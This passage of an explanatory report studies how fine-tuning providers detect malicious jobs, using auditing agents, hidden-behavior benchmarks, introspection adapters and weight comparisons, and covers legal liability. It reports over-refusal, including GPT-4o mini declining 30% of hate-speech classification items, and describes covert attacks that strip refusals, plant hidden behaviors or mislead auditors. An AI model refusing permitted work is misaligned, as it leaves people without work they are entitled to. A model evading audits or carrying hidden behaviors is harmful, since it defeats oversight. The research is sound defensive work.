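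They trained the five benign models on Alpaca, on a public collection of helpful replies called HelpSteer, on protein sequences and the diseases linked to them, on text in Kashmiri, and on the educational version of the insecure-code file. They chose some of these datasets because it is hard to judge whether they are benign. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer but nothing in most of the malicious files, so a provider that relied on the number of flags would have blocked a benign customer and missed most of the malicious ones.

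With each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, for 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of benign ones. The paper reports over 1,400 audits in all, but its nine single-agent tool sets at 260 audits each would come to 2,340.

### Results for each set of tools

The first three columns of figures give the detection rate when the provider sets the cutoff score for stopping a job so that the false positive rate is at most 0%, 1% or 5%. The last column, the AUROC, is the chance that a random audit of a malicious job scores higher than a random audit of a benign one, with ties counting half. Random guessing would give 0.5.

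| Tools | Detected at 0% | Detected at 1% | Detected at 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Data viewer | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Questions, viewer | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Questions, viewer, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Questions, viewer, tailored test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
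| Questions, viewer, summarizer | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Questions, viewer, tailored test, summarizer | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Access to the training file makes the biggest difference. An agent that can only question the models does little better than chance, because it lacks the information to choose useful questions. An agent with only the training-file viewer reaches an AUROC of 0.849. Adding the tailored test and questions raises this to 0.865, the best overall result.

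Giving the agent more tools did not always improve its results, and adding questions to the viewer made them worse in every column. Egler and colleagues found that extra tools raised the scores of malicious models and made those scores more consistent, but also raised the scores of some benign models. An agent that can probe a model in more ways is more likely to find something wrong with it, whether or not the model is malicious.

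Much of the variation in detection at the lowest false positive rates probably has little to do with the tools. Adding Python to the four tools in the row above appears to raise detection at a 1% false positive rate from 4.2% to 56.2%, and it's hard to see how a code tool could do that. At a 5% false positive rate, the three sets that include the tailored test are nearly equal, at 57.6%, 59.5% and 60.1%. At a 0% false positive rate, the threshold depends entirely on the highest score that any benign audit received, so a detection rate of 0% means that at least one benign audit scored as high as the highest malicious one.

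In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with a different agent. They built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as a secret political loyalty, and let the agent look for the behavior with 13 different tool configurations. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its success rate fell to 22.3% when it was given a tool that steers the model toward honesty, and to 30.9% with a tool that summarizes automated test conversations.

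The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap because some tools that found good evidence when tested without the agent did not help the agent. Agents mistook noise for evidence or failed to draw the right conclusion from what they found. According to the team's online summary of *AuditBench*, agents also often used a good tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. Every model in that study had a hidden behavior, so the study gives no false positive rate.

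### How much depends on one audit

With the full tool set, the agent caught 10 of 160 malicious audits (6.2%) at a cutoff of 10 and flagged no benign ones. At a cutoff of 9, it caught 90 of 160 (56.2%) and flagged one benign audit in 100. The agent's scores in the published reports are whole numbers, so 80 malicious audits and one benign audit appear to have scored exactly 9.

If that one audit had scored 8, the table would show 56.2% detection with no false positives. If a second benign audit had also scored 9, detection at a 1% false positive rate would have been about 31%. This estimate assumes that the paper interpolates linearly between neighboring cutoffs, as the row for questions alone suggests, where detection at a 1% false positive rate is a fifth of detection at 5%. A single score on a subjective scale can therefore greatly change how well the same agent appears to perform.

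One false positive in 100 independent trials is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere between about 0.03% and 5.4%. Even that range is too narrow, because the 100 audits cover only five models, and repeated audits of one model tend to agree. The protein model, for example, received high scores on average. Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size:

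$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of audits, $m$ the number per model and $\rho$ the correlation between audits of the same model. The paper doesn't report $\rho$. If it were 0.3, the 100 audits would be worth about 15 independent ones.

More audits of the same five models would not solve this. They would measure how often the agent flags those five, whereas a provider needs to know how many of its customers' jobs resemble the ones the agent tends to flag. Suppose the agent reliably flags some type of honest job and none of the five happens to be of that type. The share of such jobs among all honest ones could still be as high as

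$$1-0.05^{1/5}\approx 0.45$$

at the 95% level, and that assumes the five are a random sample. The researchers deliberately included hard cases, so the true false positive rate for everyday customer-service jobs could also be well below 1%. A provider with thousands of honest customers would need to know which it is.

Two other choices probably inflate the headline figure. The researchers set the cutoff using the same audits on which they report the results, and they highlight the best of nine tool sets at one particular false positive rate. The gap between 56.2% for the full set and 47.7% for the viewer, questions and tailored test is not firm evidence that the full set is better, because a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in eight even if all the audits were independent. The smaller set is arguably the better choice, since it still detects 45.3% when the cutoff is set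 so that no benign audit exceeds it.

The detection rate is an average over eight attacks and is uncertain. With the full tool set and a cutoff of 9, the agent caught each attack at least once in its 20 audits, but it caught some far more often than others. A malicious customer doesn't pick an attack at random, so a provider should expect a lower rate against someone who has read the study.

### Honest jobs that lost some safety

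Some of the agent's high scores for benign models were reasonable. The protein model analyzed a sequence for its potential as a weapon when the base model refused to. It also confidently named diseases for sequences it had never seen, which the agent treated as false medical information. One audit gave it a 6. The educational model also received a 6, because it wrote vulnerable code even when users hadn't asked for it. The model trained on Kashmiri tried to answer questions about bombs and poison in that language, but the answers were mostly gibberish, and it received a 4.

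None of these customers would have intended harm, but their models had still become less safe, and a provider might well want to hold them back until someone had repaired them. Egler and colleagues exempt unintentionally harmful fine-tuning from their rule that the check must not disrupt legitimate customers, yet they still count a high score for such a model as a false positive. A provider checking whether the model is safe would count some of these flags as correct, while one deciding whether to ban the customer would not.

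The difficulty may get worse as agents improve. In one audit of the Alpaca model, the agent disguised a harmful request. The base model refused it despite the disguise, but the fine-tuned model answered. The researchers acknowledge that a sufficiently skilled auditor can get harmful answers out of almost any model.

They saw the same trade-off when they changed the model behind the agent. The open model Qwen 2.5 72B gave benign jobs suitably low scores but failed to draw out the harmful behavior of the malicious ones. OpenAI's o3 fell between Qwen and Claude Sonnet 4 on both measures. With the viewer and questions, o3 detected 16.6% of malicious jobs at a 1% false positive rate, while Claude detected 20.3%.

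### What an audit costs

An audit with only the viewer and the question tool took several minutes and cost about $1. That added less than 1% to the cost of the researchers' fine-tuning jobs, which averaged $120. For a small job, the audit can cost more than the training. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 cost less than $0.20, so an audit would have cost at least five times as much. An audit with the full tool set costs more than $1, but the paper gives no figure for it.

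A provider could spend the money on repeated audits instead of more tools. In one experiment, ten agents separately audited the same job with the viewer and questions. Another agent, which had access to their full records, then read their reports and investigated further, and only its score counted. This arrangement detected 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A second opinion probably helps because a single agent can fixate on one odd example. If each run costs about $1, the total is about $11, or 9% of the cost of the average job. The arrangement also did nearly as well as the full tool set without any test of 330 requests, though it was tested on the same five benign models.

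Egler and colleagues do not consider the agent ready for production, because attackers could still often evade it. A customer who expects an AI agent to read the file could also write it to mislead the agent. The researchers' attempts to distract the agent failed, but they think a more sophisticated adversary might succeed.

### Other ways to inspect a finished model

*AuditBench* gives only limited support for the researchers' expectation that access to a model's internal workings would improve detection. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models and barely changed it on harder ones. The best tools used a second model to write many varied prompts, and with one of them the agent's success rate reached 58.0%.

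In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make fine-tuned models describe their own training. They took several hundred versions of an open model, each trained to have a known behavior, and built one adapter that made all of them report what they had learned. A provider could attach such an adapter to any customer's version of the same base model.

The researchers tested the adapter on nine models that imitate covert attacks on fine-tuning services, none of which resembled its training examples. Over five runs per model, the true behavior was among the five most likely descriptions 57.8% of the time, and the adapter identified seven of the nine models at least once. The similarity to 56.2% is a coincidence, because these tests included no benign jobs and allowed five guesses. Shenoy and colleagues also report a high false positive rate, since the adapter tends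 to describe behaviors from its own training that the model being examined doesn't have. The adapter takes many resources to build but few to use afterward, which suits a provider with many customers and few base models.

A provider also holds the weights of both models, so it can compare them without asking either one anything. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, first trained reference models on purely harmful replies, on refusals and on ordinary data. They then expressed the change in an unknown model's weights, $\Delta W$, as a mixture of the reference changes:

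$$\Delta W\approx\gamma_C\,\mu_C+\gamma_N\,\mu_N,\qquad s_H=\frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_N}$$

Here $\mu_C$ is the average change that harmful replies cause, and $\mu_N$ is the average for the two harmless kinds of training. If the best fit is $\gamma_C=0.2$ and $\gamma_N=0.6$, the score $s_H$ is 0.25. The score rose steadily with the share of harmful examples in the training file, and the AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00 in four test settings. The method distinguished models that had learned to comply from models that had learned to refuse the same requests.

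Those results come from open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The harmful examples were overt, so a moderation classifier might have caught many of them. Bao and colleagues did not test the kind of file that Egler and colleagues used, where each example looks acceptable, but their method might still recognize such a job if it changed the weights in a similar way.

*CANARY* (2026) looks for signs of harmful fine-tuning in a model's activations, without needing the model to generate replies. When Bao and colleagues ran their own version of it for comparison, its AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.73. A narrower detector does better on the attacks it targets. According to MATS, a research training program, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity can recognize one family of disguised attack with over 99% accuracy, including variants not seen in training. A provider could run a detector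 like this on every job and use the agent, which can also explain what it found, only for jobs that remain unclear.

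## Rejected jobs: telling legitimate customization from malicious fine-tuning

In July 2025, a customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the company's moderation system was blocking nearly all of their fine-tuning jobs, although the same data had passed before. In the thread, *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, the customer also described running two jobs at the same time on the same data, with only a formatting label changed. One job finished, but OpenAI blocked the other for violating its policies.

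Similar posts followed. In August, a developer reported in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* that OpenAI had rejected a file even though its public moderation classifier flagged almost nothing in it. In October, a customer reported in *Fine-tuning blocked* that a file had trained without trouble on GPT-3.5 Turbo but failed on every GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 model. Another developer replied that nobody can invest in a dataset that OpenAI might block a month later.

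These are customers' own accounts, and outsiders can't check them because the files are private. A malicious customer whose job had failed could write the same post. The threads also can't show how often OpenAI rejects legitimate jobs, since customers whose jobs go through have little reason to post.

No answer from OpenAI appears in these three threads, but the company did reply in others. The customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* was training a model to plan data analyses, and OpenAI replied that it had rolled out an update to prevent such failures. Customers in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* received the same reply. Their error messages showed that the safety test had failed to run, so OpenAI had not reached a verdict on their models. When one of them asked for a release note, OpenAI said it had no further information to share.

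In another thread, *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 wrote that OpenAI had blocked a $500 job for harassment, although the file contained only a specialized programming language. OpenAI apologized and asked the customer to file a support request. The customer later reported being told through the support system that OpenAI had never charged for the job because it had failed.

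Microsoft's customers have reported similar problems. Lin (2025), in *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*, wrote that the service had begun to classify most of her training images as CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles websites use to block bots. The service had accepted the same files a month earlier.

### Rules about uses and checks on text

Most of these disputes are about text, but a provider's rules are mostly about what customers do with a model. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that takes effect on November 20, 2026 prohibits fraud, scams, weapons development and breaking into other people's systems. It also prohibits law enforcement uses that OpenAI hasn't approved. When deciding on exceptions, OpenAI considers who the partner is, what they propose to do, which safeguards apply and what they commit to.

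These factors suggest that a provider reviewing a fine-tuning job should ask whether its policy allows the purpose, whether the job needs the harmful material, and who will be able to use the model. If the model will be used on other people or their property, the provider should also ask whether they have consented. The provider can answer few of these questions from the training file.

A security tester and an intruder may both want a model that writes working exploits, but the tester has the network owner's consent under a contract. Researchers also need permission to test OpenAI's own safeguards, because its policies forbid unsolicited safety testing.

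Content moderators need hateful and violent text to teach a model what to remove. Machlovi et al. (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, fine-tuned Phi-4, an open Microsoft model, on such text to label content as safe or unsafe and name the type of harm. A hosted model may need fine-tuning even more, because it can refuse to classify the text. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini declined to respond to 144 of 487 items (30%) in a hate speech detection task.

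Legitimate models in other fields can also produce content that falls into the categories OpenAI uses to test fine-tuned models. A crisis line might want a model that plays callers so that volunteers can practice, and its replies would fall into the category for speakers who express an intention to harm themselves. The violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, which includes most crime novels.

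Moderation classifiers can flag legitimate text. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that OpenAI's public classifier flagged 2.4% of the Wikipedia articles tested, including articles on criminal justice and the police. A police academy that fine-tuned a model on 1,000 articles with the same flag rate would have about 24 flagged examples.

A provider can just as easily approve a harmful job. Wrong car advice and insecure code can look ordinary and still make a model broadly misaligned, and ordinary instruction data can weaken refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on Alpaca and Dolly, and both became substantially more willing to answer harmful requests. When they trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, it lost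 much less of its safety. The damage seems to come mainly from what is new to the model. Honest customers can't avoid this risk entirely, because they pay for fine-tuning to teach a model something new.

### Four kinds of evidence and one fraud-detection firm

A provider can examine the training data, the changes in the model's behavior, the customer's identity and stated purpose, and the customer's later use of the model.

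| Evidence | What it can prove | What it misses | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the data | What the model will learn to write | The purpose, and harm that no single example reveals | The provider reads the customer's records, which may describe other people |
| Changed behavior | How the model responds to the requests tested | Responses to a secret signal, and whether the customer wanted the change | Small, unless replies repeat the training data |
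| Identity and stated purpose | Who is accountable | Stolen or false identities, and later changes of plan | The customer gives up documents, client names and anonymity |
| Later use | What the customer asks for | Anything that happens outside the provider's system | The provider keeps reading requests, including those of the customer's users |

Suppose a firm sells fraud detection to banks and has 5,000 scam messages that the banks' customers reported. It wants one model that labels incoming messages and another that writes new scams, so it can test whether the first catches them. Both training files contain the same 5,000 messages.

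In the labeling model's training file, each scam is part of a request, and the reply is only a label. Supervised fine-tuning computes the loss only on the replies, so the model learns to produce labels. In the writing model's file, the scams are the replies, so the model learns to write them. A check that scores each conversation as a single block of text would treat the two files much alike. A check that scores replies separately could clear the labeling file without knowing anything about the firm, but it couldn't clear the writing file that way, because a fraudster could upload an identical one.

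Reading the files also exposes people who never dealt with the provider, because reported scams may contain victims' names and phone numbers. Microsoft limits this exposure by running its evaluations in the customer's region and keeping only the verdict. But if the customer disputed a rejection, a reviewer would have to repeat the evaluation to see what had gone wrong.

Behavior tests can be enough to decide the labeling model's case. If it refuses to write scams as reliably as the base model does, a fraudster would gain little from it. The writing model will write scams, which shows only that the training worked. A more useful test is whether it now also answers requests about malware or weapons, which the firm doesn't need it to answer. If it answers more of these than the base model does, that would be a reason to hold it back, but not proof of bad intent, since the change could be accidental.

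These tests are also noisy. Fraser and colleagues trained five copies of each model, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one copy answered 73% of harmful requests and another 82%. A provider with a 78% limit would release one and block the other. Scores also varied when the researchers repeated the test on a single model, so the same file can pass one month and fail the next under the same rules.

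*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports erratic results from OpenAI's post-training evaluation. The evaluation blocked versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini trained only on text from a collection of books, yet it passed another GPT-4o model trained without any harmful data. The blocked models may have become less safe, as models trained on harmless data sometimes do, but that doesn't explain why the evaluation released other models that the researchers had deliberately trained on biased material.

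Evidence about identity helps most with the writing model. The firm can show its registration, a contract with a bank and the name of an employee responsible for the model, all of which a fraudster would have to forge or steal. But an employee could still take the model's output home, and a contract can't show what the firm will do next year. The firm also has to reveal its clients. Disclosure is much riskier for some customers, such as a researcher who studies a government's propaganda from inside the country and may not be able to give a name safely.

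In use, a legitimate customer's labeling model should receive a steady stream of messages and return short labels, and its writing model should produce varied batches with made-up names and dead links. If the writing model starts writing to named people, including real payment details, or answering victims' replies, the provider has strong evidence of fraud, but someone may already have lost money by then. Wrongly flagging a customer at this stage can also do serious harm, because the provider may cut off the whole organization.

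Privacy promises can also limit evidence about how customers later use their fine-tuned models. Microsoft lets customers of one of its services delete a fine-tuned model at any time. This protects an honest firm's secrets, but it lets a fraudster delete the model before anyone can test it again.

A reasonable provider would release the labeling model to almost any customer whose model passed the behavior tests. It would release the writing model only if it had identified the firm and the training file used made-up details, and it would monitor the model afterward. If it could not identify the customer, it should probably reject the writing model, even though most people who ask for one may be honest.

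### How many flagged jobs are malicious

Few customers ask for anything as sensitive as a model that writes scams, so a provider relies mostly on automated checks to decide which jobs need attention. Egler and colleagues tested an agent on 13 models and found a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%. If 100 of 100,000 jobs were malicious, that agent would flag about 56 malicious jobs and 999 legitimate ones, so only about 5% of its flags would be correct.

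The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{legitimate})}\times\frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

The odds before the audit are 100 to 99,900. A flag multiplies them by 56.2, to about 1 to 18. The odds remain low despite this strong evidence because the initial probability is very small.

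The share of correct flags depends heavily on the assumed number of malicious jobs, which no provider publishes. With 1,000 malicious jobs in 100,000, about 36% of flags would be correct, and with 10 it would be about 0.6%. The share also depends on the false positive rate, which the experiment could only narrow to a plausible range of about 0.03% to 5.4%. With 100 malicious jobs, the share of correct flags would fall from 65% to 1% across that range.

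A provider can improve on this by adding a step after the audit or by changing whom it audits. In the table, a second automated check is assumed to catch 80% of the malicious jobs it sees and wrongly flag 10% of the legitimate ones, while human reviewers are assumed to catch 90% and wrongly reject 5%. In the last row, 80% of legitimate jobs and 10% of malicious ones come from customers with verified identities, and the provider audits only the rest.

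| Arrangement | Malicious jobs stopped (of 100) | Legitimate jobs stopped (of 99,900) | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit only | 56 | 999 | 5% |
| Audit, then second check | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Audit, then human review | 51 | 50 | 50% |
| Audit, second check, then human review | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Audit of unverified customers only | 51 | 200 | 20% |

Each added check lets through some malicious jobs that the audit had caught. A second check also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If both tools tend to flag the same protein sequences or Kashmiri text, the second might flag half of the 999 legitimate jobs, and only about 8% of the remaining flags would be correct. Checking the customer's identity would probably add more than checking the same file again.

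Human review takes staff time and reduces customers' privacy. At half an hour per job, reviewing all 1,055 flagged jobs would take about 530 hours. About 95% of the files reviewers opened would belong to honest customers, and some would contain medical records or private messages. Running the second check before human review would cut the reviewers' work to about 72 hours and expose far fewer honest customers' files.

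### The case for strict screening and the case against it

The argument for strict screening is that a wrongly rejected customer loses time and perhaps a product launch, while a scam harms people who never agreed to any risk. If the provider blocked every flagged job in the example, it would block about 18 legitimate jobs for each malicious one. That is worthwhile if a malicious job does more than 18 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, which is plausible for a model that helps with serious violence.

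Strict screening can also help honest customers who accidentally weaken a model's refusals. A provider that blocks such a model protects the customer's users from some harm, even if it wrongly suspects the customer of malice.

But stricter screening soon rejects many more legitimate jobs for each extra malicious job it stops. If the provider in the example accepted a false positive rate of 5%, the same agent would stop about four more malicious jobs and about 4,000 more legitimate ones. Bowen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI avoids a stricter limit for training files because it would reject too many legitimate ones.

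These rejections fall mostly on people whose work involves disturbing material, and many of them are trying to reduce harm. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic who was teaching GPT-4o mini to classify political speech reported that OpenAI had rejected both the original data and a public benchmark of political posts. OpenAI's support team advised removing the problematic examples, but the results then could not have been compared with those of the researcher's other models. Another customer in the thread was blocked while working with election campaign emails. That rejection may have been right if the model was for a campaign, since OpenAI's policies prohibit political campaigning.

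Honest customers often can't fix a rejected file because they don't know what is wrong with it. *Fine tuning is almost impossible* complains that OpenAI gave neither a reason nor a line number. In *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, a customer removed every example that the public classifier assigned to any category, leaving 6% of the data, but OpenAI still rejected the file. Even adding examples of refusals to make a model safer might cause a rejection, according to a reply in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*.

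Customers then submit parts of the file to see which ones pass. A malicious customer probing the filter would do the same, so unexplained rejections make honest customers look suspicious and the provider's records less useful. A provider that doesn't want to explain every rejection could still give line numbers to customers it has already identified.

Another, more general argument for permissive screening is that malicious customers can turn to open models, so a rejection prevents harm only if the provider's model is better for the purpose. But rejected customers can use open models too, as Machlovi et al. did, which weakens their complaints. Providers therefore have reason to screen fine-tuning of their most capable models strictly and to be more lenient with models that open ones can match.

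What happens after a flag matters as much as the cutoff. A provider that bans every flagged customer needs a very low false positive rate. A provider that holds the model for a day and asks the customer a question can accept a higher rate, because an honest firm loses little by answering. OpenAI lets customers appeal decisions they think are mistaken, but a customer in the thread with the academic reported waiting a month without a reply from two OpenAI teams.

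### Approved customers

An approved-customer program lets a provider settle some of these questions in advance. OpenAI used to require approval widely. According to the history in its *Usage policies*, it once reviewed developers' applications, but in November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register and relied on automated and manual monitoring. The 2026 policies require approval for selected cases, namely national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and companies that resell direct access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI can also grant other exceptions, which may require written terms and cover only the approved customer, use and conditions.

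That last restriction would prevent the fraud-detection firm from using a harmless first request to get permission for a dangerous second one, because approval to train the labeling model wouldn't cover the writing model. The provider could also compare the firm's later requests with a written purpose. If a firm was approved to write test messages and then produced 50,000 of them in a week, the provider would have reason to ask for an explanation.

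The main objection is that such programs favor customers who are easy to recognize. A large bank has references and a compliance officer, but a two-person charity that tracks hate speech may have neither. Providers can reduce this bias by accepting other evidence, such as a recommendation from a university or an established charity, though checking it takes staff time. Programs that can't process applications within weeks would in practice exclude academics and small firms.

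Approval also makes an account more valuable to steal. In the example with verified customers, ten malicious jobs come from verified accounts, and all ten pass if the provider doesn't audit those accounts. Auditing them would catch about six but also flag about 800 legitimate jobs. Finding the ten by monitoring how verified customers use their models would probably take less work, because the provider already knows what each customer is supposed to be doing.

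## Who is responsible for a fine-tuned model under contracts and law

If a fine-tuned model harms someone, the customer who chose its training data and the provider that trained and ran it both had a part in it. Their contract divides some of the responsibility between them, but it can't bind the victim. The European Union's 2024 AI Act adds duties that depend on who counts as a model's provider.

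### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI's 2026 usage policies prohibit "circumventing our safeguards" in any use of its services. This covers a customer who trains a model to remove its refusals, although the policies never mention fine-tuning. Other bans cover what that customer might do with the trained model. For example, someone who repeated the 2023 email experiments to collect strangers' addresses would break the ban on compiling private information without permission.

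OpenAI's ban on circumventing safeguards doesn't mention intent, so it is unclear whether it covers a company whose ordinary training file unintentionally weakens a model's refusals. The word "circumventing" suggests a deliberate act. But OpenAI doesn't have to prove a motive to withhold access, because it reserves the right to do so whenever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else.

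The training section of OpenAI's policies covers customers who use its models or their outputs to train substitutes for them. OpenAI's reason is that this can transfer capabilities without the safeguards. Malicious fine-tuning inside OpenAI's own service has much the same result, a capable model without its safeguards, but only the general bans apply to it.

Customers who break OpenAI's rules may lose access or face "other penalties", which the company doesn't specify. Losing access is a mild penalty for someone who already has the instructions or addresses they wanted. The consequences go beyond the contract only for apparent child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI reports to a US clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Amazon can also suspend customers, and those who fine-tune Claude on its service must follow Anthropic's usage policies as well.

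A customer can also lose financial protection. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include an indemnity, a promise to cover claims that a customer's use of a model's output infringes someone else's intellectual property. The indemnity doesn't apply if the customer had no right to use the files the model was fine-tuned on, ignored or disabled safety features, or should have known that the output was likely to infringe.

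If two makers of writing software each fine-tune a model that reproduces pages of a recent novel, the one that trained on pirated books would probably lose the indemnity. The one that trained on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels might keep it if it had no reason to expect the copying. That condition became harder to meet in 2026, when Liu and colleagues showed that training on Woolf can make a model reproduce passages from modern books.

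The indemnity clause doesn't help a customer whose chatbot gives someone dangerous advice. GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users customize without training. OpenAI's service terms make the builder of a GPT solely responsible, as between the builder and OpenAI, for output based on the builder's content. The service terms have no matching rule for fine-tuned models, though OpenAI's main agreement with a customer may determine who is responsible.

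### When a customer becomes a provider under EU law

The EU AI Act defines a model's "provider" as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. OpenAI is the provider of its base models, and a customer who changes a model enough could become a provider.

Providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, must document them, give information to companies that build products on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

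The Act doesn't specify when fine-tuning makes a customer a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses the amount of computation:

$$C_{\text{mod}}>\tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{orig}}$$

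$C_{\text{mod}}$ is the computation used to modify the model, and $C_{\text{orig}}$ is the computation used to train the original model. A customer who can't know or estimate $C_{\text{orig}}$ replaces it with $10^{25}$ if the original model has systemic risk, and with $10^{23}$ otherwise. Customers of hosted services will often need these values because providers rarely publish the size of their models or how much training data they used.

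For many large language models, the Commission approximates the computation as

$$C\approx 6\,P\,D$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens processed in training. A job that trains a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about $6\times10^{11}\times10^{7}=6\times10^{18}$ operations. One third of $10^{25}$ is about $3.3\times10^{24}$, or more than 500,000 times as much. The table gives other jobs on the same model, assuming 500 tokens per example in the smallest.

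| Job | Tokens processed | Operations | Distance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples, five epochs | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 220 million times |
| 10 million tokens, one epoch | 10 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 556,000 times |
| 10 million tokens, three epochs | 30 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 185,000 times |
| A job at the threshold | 5.6 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | none |

Even with the lower substitute of $10^{23}$, the job with 10 million tokens would be about 5,600 times too small to qualify. If the customer knows how much compute the base model's training used, the number of weights is the same on both sides and cancels out, so the customer would have to train on more than a third as many tokens as the base model's developer did. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and calls the criterion mainly forward-looking.

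The rule's weakness is that it measures the scale of a change and not its danger. A job as small as the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo uses hundreds of millions of times less computation than the threshold. Because the computation figure is only indicative, one could argue that such a job meets the European Commission's broader test by significantly changing a model's systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* weakens that argument, since it gives the one-third figure as the specific condition and describes the cases that meet it as exceptional.

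The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Amendments to the Act that entered into force in July 2026 did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, later explained in a set of answers that duties may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the resulting system.

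The $10^{25}$ figure may change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ would also raise the substitute threshold tenfold, putting customers even further below it.

### What stays with the original provider

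A customer below the threshold has no duties as a model provider, but it is unclear whether the original provider's duties extend to the customer's version. That depends partly on who modified the model, which the European Commission decides case by case. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor when a model is fine-tuned through an API.

The company that runs a hosted service has that control, so it may count as the modifier even though the customer wrote the training file. The Commission treats any later development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. For the fine-tuned versions, the company would then still have to keep its documentation current and, if the model has systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk.

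If the customer counts as the modifier, the division of responsibility is less clear, because the guidelines treat modifications by other parties separately. The one-third threshold rests partly on the assumption that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change systemic risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The loss of refusals is easy to foresee because researchers have published evidence of it since 2023, so a provider that sells fine-tuning would struggle to argue that it didn't know about the risk.

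Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards and order a model's withdrawal. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. That group includes GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI plans to stop accepting fine-tuning jobs about seven months before the deadline.

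### Duties that can still reach the customer

A customer who builds a product on a fine-tuned model may be the provider of an AI system, which is a separate status with its own duties. Since August 2, 2026, companies that offer chatbots in the EU have had to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This rule wouldn't stop the politics chatbot in Pelrine and colleagues' example, which could disclose that it is an AI and still mislead voters about a candidate.

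The AI Act's ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques is more relevant to that chatbot. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). But it requires actual or likely significant harm, and a slanted answer to one voter might not qualify.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk may become its legal provider, regardless of how much computation the modification uses. Suppose a retailer fine-tunes a model to rank job applicants and managers rely mainly on its scores. Draft guidance summarized in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) would class that tool as high-risk, even if the training file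 had only 50 examples.

These duties apply to hiring tools from December 2, 2027. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one by sharing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and by giving it targeted access for testing. If this applies to the company running the fine-tuning service, that company would presumably have to tell the retailer that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behavior.

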